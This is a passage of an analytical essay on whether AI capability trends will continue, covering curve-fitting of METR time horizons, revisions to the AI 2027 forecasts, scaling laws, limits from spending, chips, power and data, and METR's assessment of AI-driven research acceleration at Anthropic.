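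A defender of the plateau model could correctly reply that a logistic curve slows only gradually after its steepest point, and that a higher ceiling would fit the new data. But if defenders raise the ceiling after every strong new model, their forecast can't fail. Supporters of the exponential have made a similar adjustment by shortening the doubling time from seven months to about four. The paper's more modest claim, that a good exponential fit can't rule out a plateau, still holds.

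### Testing curves on later data

A fairer way to compare curves is to fit them to early models and see how well they predict later ones. Epoch AI did this in April 2026. For METR's horizons, the researchers first fitted each candidate curve only to models released up to January 2024 and measured its error on later ones. They then added one more model to the fitting data and repeated the process. Their main score was the average error over the following six months.

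They tested eight candidates against the logarithm of METR's horizon, so a straight line means exponential growth in the horizon itself. The simplest was one straight line through all the data. Another used two unconnected straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, and a third was a line with one bend. The other five all steepened over time, and the most extreme was a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

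Epoch AI applied these curves to four metrics: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's 50 percent horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning coding problems. On the first three, the two separate lines predicted best. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several of the steepening curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

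WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its data best. Models on this benchmark get only five attempts to submit working code and have no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions. The index also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

The test is better than comparing fits to old data, but the researchers chose the candidates after the fact. By April 2026 the field knew that reasoning models had done well, but someone fitting curves in January 2024 would not have thought to draw a separate line for them. Epoch AI also notes that reasoning models arrived together with more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer, so reasoning itself may not explain the split.

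More importantly for the plateau question, none of the eight candidates is S-shaped. The separate lines or the bent line could have shown a recent slowdown, but didn't, so the study is good evidence that progress sped up and hadn't visibly slowed by spring 2026. But a reasoning trend that had reached only a tenth of its ceiling would have looked just as straight.

### Chains of S-curves

Many people who expect the trend to continue accept that every individual technique levels off. They argue that a long exponential is a chain of S-curves, in which a new technique takes over as the old one stops improving. The standard example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. People repeatedly predicted that physical limits would soon end the doubling, but it continued for decades because engineers kept finding new materials, transistor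 shapes and ways of printing smaller features.

Ge and colleagues describe recent AI progress in the same way. They say larger models and more data drove the early growth until this became too expensive, and then reasoning took over. But they draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that extending the exponential means predicting further breakthroughs as large as reasoning, and "there is no guarantee" of those.

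Whether a trend lasts depends on when new techniques arrive, not just whether they do. Suppose each technique can double the time horizon four times before it is exhausted. At one doubling every four months, developers need a new technique of the same size every 16 months. If one arrives eight months late, the horizon falls two doublings behind the trend, a factor of four. Ge and colleagues prove that when several logistic components multiply together and all are present from the start, growth is fastest at the beginning and slows each time one flattens. For growth to follow a straight line on a logarithmic chart, new components must be added along the way.

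Moore's law also shows that a trend can end for one quantity and continue for another. The clock speeds of ordinary processors stopped rising quickly in the mid-2000s, but transistor counts kept doubling, and chipmakers used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip. Moore's law is a favourable example, though, because it became famous for lasting. Passenger aircraft, by contrast, got much faster for half a century and then stopped getting faster.

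The best reply to Ge and colleagues is that developers may not need a breakthrough for every advance. In late 2025, many in the industry thought that AI agents wouldn't do significant work without a major addition, such as the ability to keep learning after training. Then Claude Opus 4.5 came out, and tens of thousands of programmers reported that agents could now carry out whole projects. Wiblin found no progress on any of the supposed obstacles. The best explanation he knows is that developers used more data, computing power and reinforcement learning until errors at individual steps became rare enough for long tasks to succeed. This weakens the case for an early plateau, but it doesn't show how long developers can keep increasing those inputs.

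### Forecasts that came in too low

Forecasters' past results are another way to judge these arguments, but Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has too few forecasts with known outcomes to tell which forecasters are reliable. Much of the record consists of people changing their minds.

Most of those changes have been towards earlier dates. In surveys of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023, and the date for full automation of labour moved 48 years closer. Predictions on the forecasting site Metaculus went from about 50 years away to about five. Sarma and colleagues also report that the wording of a question can shift survey answers by 10 to 15 years, so a single 13-year change is weak evidence. The fact that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved in the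 same direction is stronger evidence.

Opinion has also swung much more than the measurements. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought they would need another decade. Two months later he said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Wiblin notes that GPT-5, which the public considered a flop in summer 2025, was exactly on the existing capabilities trend. People who had extended the trend line would have been less surprised than people who followed public opinion. Even Cotra, who works at METR, had expected slower progress.

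### Forecasts that came in too high

The best-documented forecast that ran ahead of events is AI 2027, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. In it, AI progresses from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the scenario's first-year predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and concluded that progress on quantitative measures was about 65 percent of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, the scenario's 2027 events would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. In July they revised the figure to about 75 percent. The figure depends on how they average the predictions. In February, the mean was already 75 percent when they counted each prediction separately instead of by category.

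One of the forecasts that missed was for SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. According to a comment on tdo's post, the best score was about 64 percent when the scenario came out, and the forecast was 85 percent by the end of August 2025. The actual score that month was 75 percent, so the gain was roughly half of what was predicted.

Another commenter in the same thread compared GPT-5's 80 percent time horizon of 25 minutes with the AI 2027 curve, which showed four hours by the end of 2025. The commenter saw this as strong evidence against the scenario's assumption that the doubling time would keep shrinking. But *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that Claude Mythos Preview reached about four hours in early 2026. On that measure the forecast was only months early, and someone who rejected it in August 2025 would have had to reconsider by May 2026. The essay also argues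 that the AI 2027 forecast is much further off for real research work.

### The revisions of 2026

Kokotajlo's group moved its forecasts later after publishing AI 2027, and then earlier again. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. His median moved partly because he had shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He had also lowered the 80 percent horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 impressed him. That second change removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his new rate, and it came from his judgement of one model.

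By August the group had lost some confidence in this method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) call it a huge weakness that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They began to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, and their forecast dates became slightly earlier.

The largest revision followed on 10 November. Five days earlier, METR had estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI's own contribution. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. This means a system so capable that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AIs. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group,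 gave such a system only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. The group also puts the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

Lifland and colleagues calculate that METR's estimate implies a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. In August, the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. They then kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, and the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher became February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. When something happens that was this unlikely under a model, the model may be wrong in ways that discarding most of its runs doesn't fix. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error but reached no firm conclusion.

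Other forecasters had also been too cautious about 2026. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But all these revisions rest heavily on one report that outsiders can't check properly. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports, and one sceptic wrote that the report "is missing too much".

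Some people who agree with the direction of the new dates still think the group has moved them too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent and says it would be surprising but not shocking if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

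## Can the money, chips, power and data behind the trend keep growing?

Anyone who extends the trend assumes that developers will keep putting far more resources into each new model, as they have so far. The training compute of leading language models, meaning the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

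Developers also rely on algorithmic efficiency (how little compute they need to reach a given level of performance), training data, reinforcement learning, and the computation a model uses when it answers. The trend would slow if these grew twofold a year instead of fivefold, even if none of them ran out.

### Why steady gains need multiplying inputs

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, for how a model's prediction error falls as training gets bigger. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known early one in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). If developers divide their compute C sensibly between a bigger model and more text, the formula is

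error ∝ C^(−0.05).

Using ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89, a cut of about 11 percent. The next tenfold increase cuts 11 percent of what is left. Halving the error takes 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times. Toby Ord gave the same figure to 80,000 Hours and called this a "pretty bad scaling relationship".

Later work revised both the training advice and the formula. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers had been making models too big and training them on too little text. They recommended increasing model size and the amount of text at the same rate, so with 100 times the compute, a developer would train a model ten times larger on ten times more text. Their formula also includes a minimum error that scaling can't remove, because text can't be predicted perfectly. The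 2020 formula has no such minimum, so it implies that error can keep falling toward zero.

With the fitted values, ten times the compute removes about 30 percent of the error above the floor. This figure is higher than 11 percent mostly because the floor is subtracted first. If the floor is 1.7 and a model's error is 2.0, removing 30 percent of the difference lowers the error to 1.91, an improvement of less than 5 percent. Under either formula, each further improvement of the same size takes a multiple of the compute needed for the last one.

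Ord's figure of a million times more compute to halve the error makes scaling look worse than it has been in practice, because models got much better with smaller reductions in error. Going from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 each took about 100 times more pretraining compute. By the 2020 formula, that cuts the error by only about 21 percent, yet users found the difference enormous.

### How fast each input is growing

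Only the first of these rates is both recent and reasonably well measured.

| Input | Growth per year | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5-fold | 4- to 6-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2.8-fold | 1.8- to 5.3-fold, estimated in 2024 |
| Training data | 2.2-fold needed to match compute | calculated, not measured |
| Reinforcement learning compute | roughly 10-fold per model from o1 to GPT-5 | inferred from charts; no public figure for 2026 |
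| Computation for answering | 3- to 4-fold in tokens the world can serve | informal estimate |

The interval for training compute comes from Epoch AI. Training costs rise 3.5-fold a year and a dollar buys 1.49 times as much chip performance each year, so training compute grows about fivefold a year. However, companies have become secretive about their training runs. The largest run Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4 from 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* puts the largest pretraining run of 2026 at about 1.3 × 10^27, probably for Anthropic's Mythos 5, but this is one writer's estimate.

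The efficiency figure comes from an earlier Epoch AI paper, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, with an interval of 5 to 14 months. Multiplying fivefold yearly growth in compute by 2.8-fold yearly growth in efficiency gives about 14-fold yearly growth in "effective compute". The data figure follows from the 2022 recipe, in which text should grow with the square root of compute.

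The figure for answering comes from Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), which also estimates that demand for tokens grows about tenfold a year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw chip performance grew 2.6-fold. Agents depend heavily on memory and on the links between chips, and both have improved too.

Training compute has grown partly because developers have lengthened training runs by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Epoch AI expects runs to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027, with an interval of 2025 to 2029. If a run takes longer than that, a rival who starts later with better chips and methods can finish with a better model. Once runs stop getting longer, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless developers added chips faster.

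### The wall of 2024 and 2025

Scaling had already appeared to fail once, in November 2024, when Hürriyet Daily News' *Is artificial intelligence’s meteoric rise beginning to slow?* reported that people in the industry were starting to admit that more data and computing power no longer improved language models as quickly as before. Gary Marcus said he had always called it a fantasy that scaling would lead to AGI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted "There is no wall" and did not elaborate.

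OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, after using about ten times as much pretraining compute as for GPT-4. Many people found it disappointing, which seemed to prove the sceptics right. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer, for its article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. Earlier GPT models had each used about 100 times more compute than the one before, but GPT-5, released that summer, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5.

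You's explanation is that OpenAI didn't have enough chips. A pretraining run of 10^27 operations, the size expected from the old pattern, would have needed at least 200,000 of the company's roughly 500,000 chips, and probably more. It would have used about half of them for three months, when OpenAI also needed them to serve customers and run experiments. Reasoning training offered similar gains for a tiny fraction of the cost.

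The disappointment with GPT-4.5 is also roughly what a scaling law predicts. Ten times the compute is only half the usual 100-fold jump between GPT generations on a logarithmic scale. People were also comparing the model with reasoning models, which had just improved very quickly at mathematics and coding.

Pretraining then resumed. You expected no run of 10^27 operations before 2027, so if the estimate for Mythos 5 is right, the first such run came earlier than expected. The recent fall in OpenAI's log-perplexity series also suggests that pretraining could still improve models a lot. The 2024 reports were right that pretraining had become a poor use of compute for a time, but it was wrong to conclude that AI progress was stalling, because developers had other productive uses for their compute.

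### Seven trillion dollars

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on buildings, chips and other equipment in 2025 and planned about $725 billion for 2026, as Tom's Hardware (2026) reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Not all of this goes to AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses. The increase is 77 percent. Four more years at that rate give

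$725 billion × 1.77⁴ ≈ $7.1 trillion in 2030.

*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, Epoch AI, 2026) puts $1 trillion of annual spending at almost 1 percent of world output and 3 percent of American output. Seven trillion would therefore be nearly 7 percent of today's world output, or about a fifth of America's. The economy will be larger by 2030, but $7 trillion would still be an unusually large share of it.

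Analysts don't expect 77 percent growth to last another year. The companies' latest spending plans for 2026 add up to $720–740 billion, and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027. Bank of America estimates up to $1.163 trillion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). From the middle of the 2026 range, those figures mean growth of 37 and 59 percent. At 37 percent a year, spending would reach about $2.6 trillion in 2030, a bit over a third of the extrapolated figure.

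When spending growth slows, growth in computing power slows proportionally less, because chips keep getting better. If a dollar still buys 1.49 times as much performance each year, spending 77 percent more buys about 2.6 times as much new compute, and spending 37 percent more buys about twice as much.

The companies used to pay for this expansion out of their profits. Their combined free cash flow, the money left after investment, fell to $62 billion in the year to September 2026 from $209 billion a year earlier, Fitzgerald reports. Bank of America expects it to be about -$163 billion in 2027. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) concludes that even four very profitable companies can no longer fund the expansion internally. Investors have noticed, and The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent, lost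 nearly $500 billion in market value the day after its October results, though its cloud sales had more than doubled.

Outside lenders may fill the gap. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes nearly $50 billion of debt raised for Anthropic's data centres and chips. Anthropic announced the plan behind this borrowing when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. For the chips, a separate company borrows $34.5 billion, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years, using the lease payments to repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the chips, covers most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without that protection, at 8.5 percent interest, compared with 5.75 percent for the largest protected part.

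Lenders agreed to much of this before Anthropic's revenue jumped to more than $47 billion by May 2026, so money probably won't be the first constraint. But Broadcom and Google, which gives similar guarantees on the data centres, both earn a lot from AI. If demand for AI fell sharply, its guarantors' profits would fall just as Anthropic became less able to pay.

### Chips and electricity

OpenAI and Anthropic can grow faster than the chip industry for a while by taking a larger share of its output. By You's estimate, they together used only 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. If these rates held for both companies, a combined share of 20 percent would rise to 40 percent in about two and a half years and 80 percent in five.

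After that, they can grow only as fast as chip production. Chip sales, measured by total computing power, are growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. To restore fourfold growth, spending on AI equipment would have to rise about 2.7-fold every year, even with better chips. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, that comes to more than $7 trillion in 2029 and nearly $20 trillion in 2030. You thinks such growth is feasible only if AI has begun to accelerate the whole economy. He doesn't expect a sudden halt, since a constant budget would still add chips every year and developers could still find better methods.

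Projecting electricity demand gives a similar result. OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, and the company's internal forecast for 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts. If that means 12 gigawatts, capacity is growing 2.5-fold a year. Three more years at that rate would take OpenAI to about 190 gigawatts in 2030, compared with the United States' average electricity use of a little under 500 gigawatts.

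Developers are already struggling to build data centres fast enough. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so developers need to start now on any they want to use in late 2028. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million by January 2028, so the largest single site is growing a little more than twofold a year. Training compute can grow fivefold a year only if developers also link several sites together or give each run a larger share of their chips. In October, Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering capacity.

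These figures suggest slower growth in compute from about 2028 rather than a stop. Epoch AI itself thinks the main trends are likely to continue through 2030.

### Running out of text

The supply of human-written text grows more slowly than the supply of chips. In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Villalobos and colleagues estimated that developers would use up the public stock of this text between 2026 and 2032. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* forecasts that the largest pretraining run will grow about 15-fold between 2026 and 2028, and that better use of sparsity, where only a fraction of the model works on each token, will double the benefit to 30-fold. But it also expects the 2028 model to have 4.5 times less data than it needs, which might cut the benefit to about 20-fold. On that estimate, a serious shortage would remove a third of the gain, which is less than half a year of growth.

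Developers can also stretch the supply of data. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on new text. Developers can also use models to generate solutions, keep the ones that pass an automatic check, and train the next model on them. These solutions contain full chains of reasoning, which people rarely write down. This may not work in subjects where a program can't check the answers, so a data shortage could make progress more uneven across subjects before it slows progress overall.

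### Is cheap reinforcement learning over?

Ord thinks reinforcement learning, the method that revived progress in 2024, has nearly used up its easy gains. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* compares two charts that OpenAI published with o1, both showing scores on the AIME, a mathematics competition. When the model used 100 times more compute to answer, its score rose from about 20 to 80 percent. When OpenAI used 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning, the score rose only from about 33 to 66 percent. That is about half the gain, so raising the score from 20 to 80 percent through reinforcement learning would take two 100-fold increases, or 10,000 times more compute.

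This was still good value because developers started with so little reinforcement learning. Suppose it uses 1 percent as much compute as pretraining. A tenfold increase raises total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining amount, or by 9 percent. But once the two stages use equal compute, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total from 2 to 11 times the pretraining amount, or 5.5-fold. xAI suggested in July 2025 that Grok 4 used equal compute for both stages. Ord estimates that an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times more reinforcement learning compute, which nobody could pay for.

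Developers would then have to rely on longer, more expensive answers. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord applies this point to METR's chart. He calculates an hourly cost for each model by dividing the cost of a task at its time horizon by the time a person would need. For o3 on tasks of about an hour and a half, he gets $350 an hour, compared with $120 for a human software engineer, and o3 fails half of those tasks. Models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour, so METR's trend might show what is possible long before it is affordable. Ord admits that he had few models to compare and that METR had only estimated the prices for OpenAI's models.

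Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) answers both arguments. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the o1 charts, and Ord had to read the slopes from a handful of points. Better training methods can also change the slopes. In one much smaller-scale experiment, a newer method had more than twice the slope of an older one. If OpenAI could double its slope, the 10,000-fold increase would shrink to 100-fold.

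The reply on cost is stronger, because the price of reaching a given level of ability falls roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. It falls because developers train smaller models to imitate larger ones, shorten the reasoning and buy better chips. In April 2025, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to score about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million for about the same score. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the total cost fell about threefold in those eight months. At those rates, o3's $350 would drop to the human price in six to eight months.

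So high prices probably delay the use of a new ability by only months. They matter more if the price of frontier abilities rises faster than the price of older ones falls, but Ord has too little data to show whether this is happening. Epoch AI also concedes that small models trained to imitate large ones tend to be brittle and may do better on benchmarks than in practice.

Some forecasters think the time horizon has grown faster since 2024 because of a one-off expansion, in which developers moved existing compute into reinforcement learning. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of the training budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget, so they expect the doubling time to return from about three and a half months to about seven. Even if growth slows after two years at the faster rate, those years would bring nearly seven doublings instead of three and a half, and horizons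 would stay about ten times longer than they would otherwise have been.

Reinforcement learning can still help when it gets expensive, though. Another 1,000-fold increase might bring as much improvement as the last one but take longer to arrive. The Epoch Capabilities Index has also kept to its faster trend in 2026, which is evidence against an early return to the old pace. Ord himself expected little slowing by now, so the main test of his argument is still to come. In *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord*, he says developers probably still had room for two tenfold increases in reinforcement learning, and he predicts "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026".

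### Todd's window

Benjamin Todd combined these limits in a 2025 forecast, arguing that every driver of progress could keep growing until about 2028 and that compute growth would most likely slow between 2028 and 2032. He expected the largest training runs of 2028 to cost around $10 billion, which big technology companies can afford. The next tenfold increase would require hundreds of billions in investment, and the one after that trillions. AI chips might also use about 4 percent of American electricity by 2028, and a tenfold increase would bring that to 40 percent.

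He also thought people would become scarce. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, and each discovery makes the next one harder to find. Slower compute growth would hurt research too, because researchers test ideas by training models. Growth in these inputs could therefore slow together. With effective compute growing 14-fold a year, a thousandfold increase takes about 2.6 years. If compute and efficiency each grew by only 50 percent a year, it would take 8.5 years.

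Todd concluded that the years to about 2030 are unusually important. Either AI becomes useful enough to pay for further growth and help with the research, or progress slows considerably. He put the two outcomes at roughly even odds, though he said his estimate varied from 30 to 80 percent depending on the day.

The financial limit has moved further away since then. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 and that its compute spending is growing fourfold a year. A company that had little revenue three years ago can now afford a training run that looked barely affordable in 2025. But faster spending also uses up the room for growth sooner. Revenue can justify another trillion dollars of orders, but power stations and chip factories still take time to build. Todd's argument about physical limits has held up better than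 his argument about financial ones, and it still puts the slowdown at around 2028 to 2032 unless AI speeds up the research or the construction.

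## Will AI that helps with AI research keep the trend going?

Moore's law held for decades while human engineers, thinking at human speed, designed each generation of chips. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky argues that nobody should assume such a trend would continue unchanged with different engineers, because it depends on their effort and speed. He imagines minds that run a million times faster than ours, which would experience the two years between doublings as two million years. It would be strange to expect them to still take two years for each doubling.

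The usual reply is that besides thinking, engineers build prototypes, wait for factories and run tests, and faster thinking doesn't shorten those steps. Suppose a new generation of chips takes 18 months of thinking and six of waiting. Minds a million times faster would need six months instead of 24, so chips would improve four times as fast. But that would still break the old trend, and very fast thinkers would also look for ways to learn more from each test.

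Much of the waiting in AI research is for chips to run experiments on. Whether AI can sustain the trend or speed it up depends on how much of the research it can do and how much the remaining inputs, such as chips, limit progress.

### A model of the feedback loop

Economists often combine inputs with a Cobb-Douglas function, which multiplies them after raising each to a power. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, then

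research = labour^½ × compute^½.

Ten times the labour with the same compute gives only √10, or about 3.2 times as much research.

Suppose AI does the labour, and each doubling of algorithmic efficiency doubles the amount of labour available. With the same compute, each doubling makes research √2 ≈ 1.41 times as fast. But ideas get harder to find, so each doubling takes k times as much research as the one before. The time between doublings is therefore multiplied by k / 1.41 each time.

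If k is 1.2 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next three take about 10.2, 8.6 and 7.3 months. Each gain speeds up research by more than the added difficulty of the next gain slows it down, so progress keeps accelerating without any extra compute. Taken literally, the formula fits infinitely many doublings into 6.6 years, so some limit it leaves out would eventually have to slow progress.

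If k is 1.6, the doublings take 12, 13.6, 15.4 and 17.4 months. AI still does all the labour and gets better at it, but progress slows because new ideas get harder to find faster than the labour grows.

Real companies keep adding compute, which changes the second case a lot. Suppose compute for experiments doubles every year. Progress settles at a steady rate when research grows just fast enough to pay for the harder ideas. If g is the number of efficiency doublings a year, that happens when

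½g + ½ = g × log₂ 1.6 ≈ 0.68g, and so g ≈ 2.8.

With a fixed number of human researchers instead of AI labour, the first term disappears and g is only about 0.74. The loop would gradually make software progress almost four times as fast, but no faster, and progress would slow again if compute stopped growing. So even a large, lasting acceleration can't show whether AI research has passed the threshold for runaway progress.

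### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most detailed outside evidence on whether such a loop is already running. METR staff worked on it at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

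According to thezvi, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, past records of training efficiency, figures on training compute and headcount, and Anthropic's spending on running AI agents. Anthropic refused a small number of requests and dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. METR worked from records and interviews and didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself.

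To measure progress, METR used Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called the AECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as it did between October 2023 and October 2025.

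METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence it couldn't publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Epoch AI had already found that progress across the industry sped up in April 2024, so METR is describing a second acceleration.

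This result depends heavily on unreleased models. According to thezvi, a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with no lasting change of pace, can explain the scores of Anthropic's public models alone. But Anthropic also finished training three internal models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. With the newer models included, the estimate rose from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document to 1.9, and a single jump became a less convincing explanation.

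### What the interval leaves out

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR found most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. A value of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. A company can seem to speed up merely by reaching a part of the scale where points are easier to gain, as in Lewis's objection to the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated.

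METR had better evidence, but the public can't see it. The study's terms let Anthropic remove any non-public information, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, this included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to speed up. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

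The missing evidence might not settle the matter even if Anthropic published it. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that METR staff and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it.

There is some reason to trust METR's independence. It kept control of its conclusions and disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. It also criticised Anthropic's account. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version of the same document.

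The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, set a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Because the uncertainty is so wide, a rule that depends on a factor of exactly two gives the company a lot of room for interpretation.

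### Catching up with rivals

Anthropic's models may also have improved quickly because they had been behind. Suppose the industry's best score rises 15 points a year, and a company that starts 10 points behind catches up in a year. It has gained 25 points, about 1.7 times the industry's rate. After catching up, it can keep gaining 25 points a year only by pulling far ahead of everyone else.

METR's figures give this explanation some support. Its estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers, and it lists an unusually slow historical rate at Anthropic among the reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration. METR says the gap could also exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

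For a forecast about AI in general, 1.4 is probably the more useful number, though it presumably leaves out other companies' unreleased models. It is also more consistent with Epoch AI's public index, which has risen at roughly the same rate since 2024. If Anthropic was only catching up, its progress should slow once it leads, so the scores of its next few models will be much more informative than further analysis of the old ones.

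Another explanation looks weaker than it did in the spring. Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration* that the jump on agentic tasks (where a model acts over many steps) was a single data point and might come from an unusually large, unrepeatable increase in training compute. METR has now seen Anthropic's compute figures and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

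### How much of it was AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but stresses that this is subjective. If the pace is now 1.9 times the old one, AI alone would have raised it to roughly 1.7 times, since 80 percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. METR thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025, when the faster trend began, so AI may have sustained the acceleration without starting it.

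Anthropic's staff don't agree on the cause either. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. But Anthropic was hiring during the earlier period too, so more staff can explain a change of pace only if headcount or the quality of recruits grew faster than before. The same goes for spending on data or experiments. METR's public conclusion rules out faster growth in *training* compute, but not a large increase in the chips Anthropic gave its researchers for experiments.

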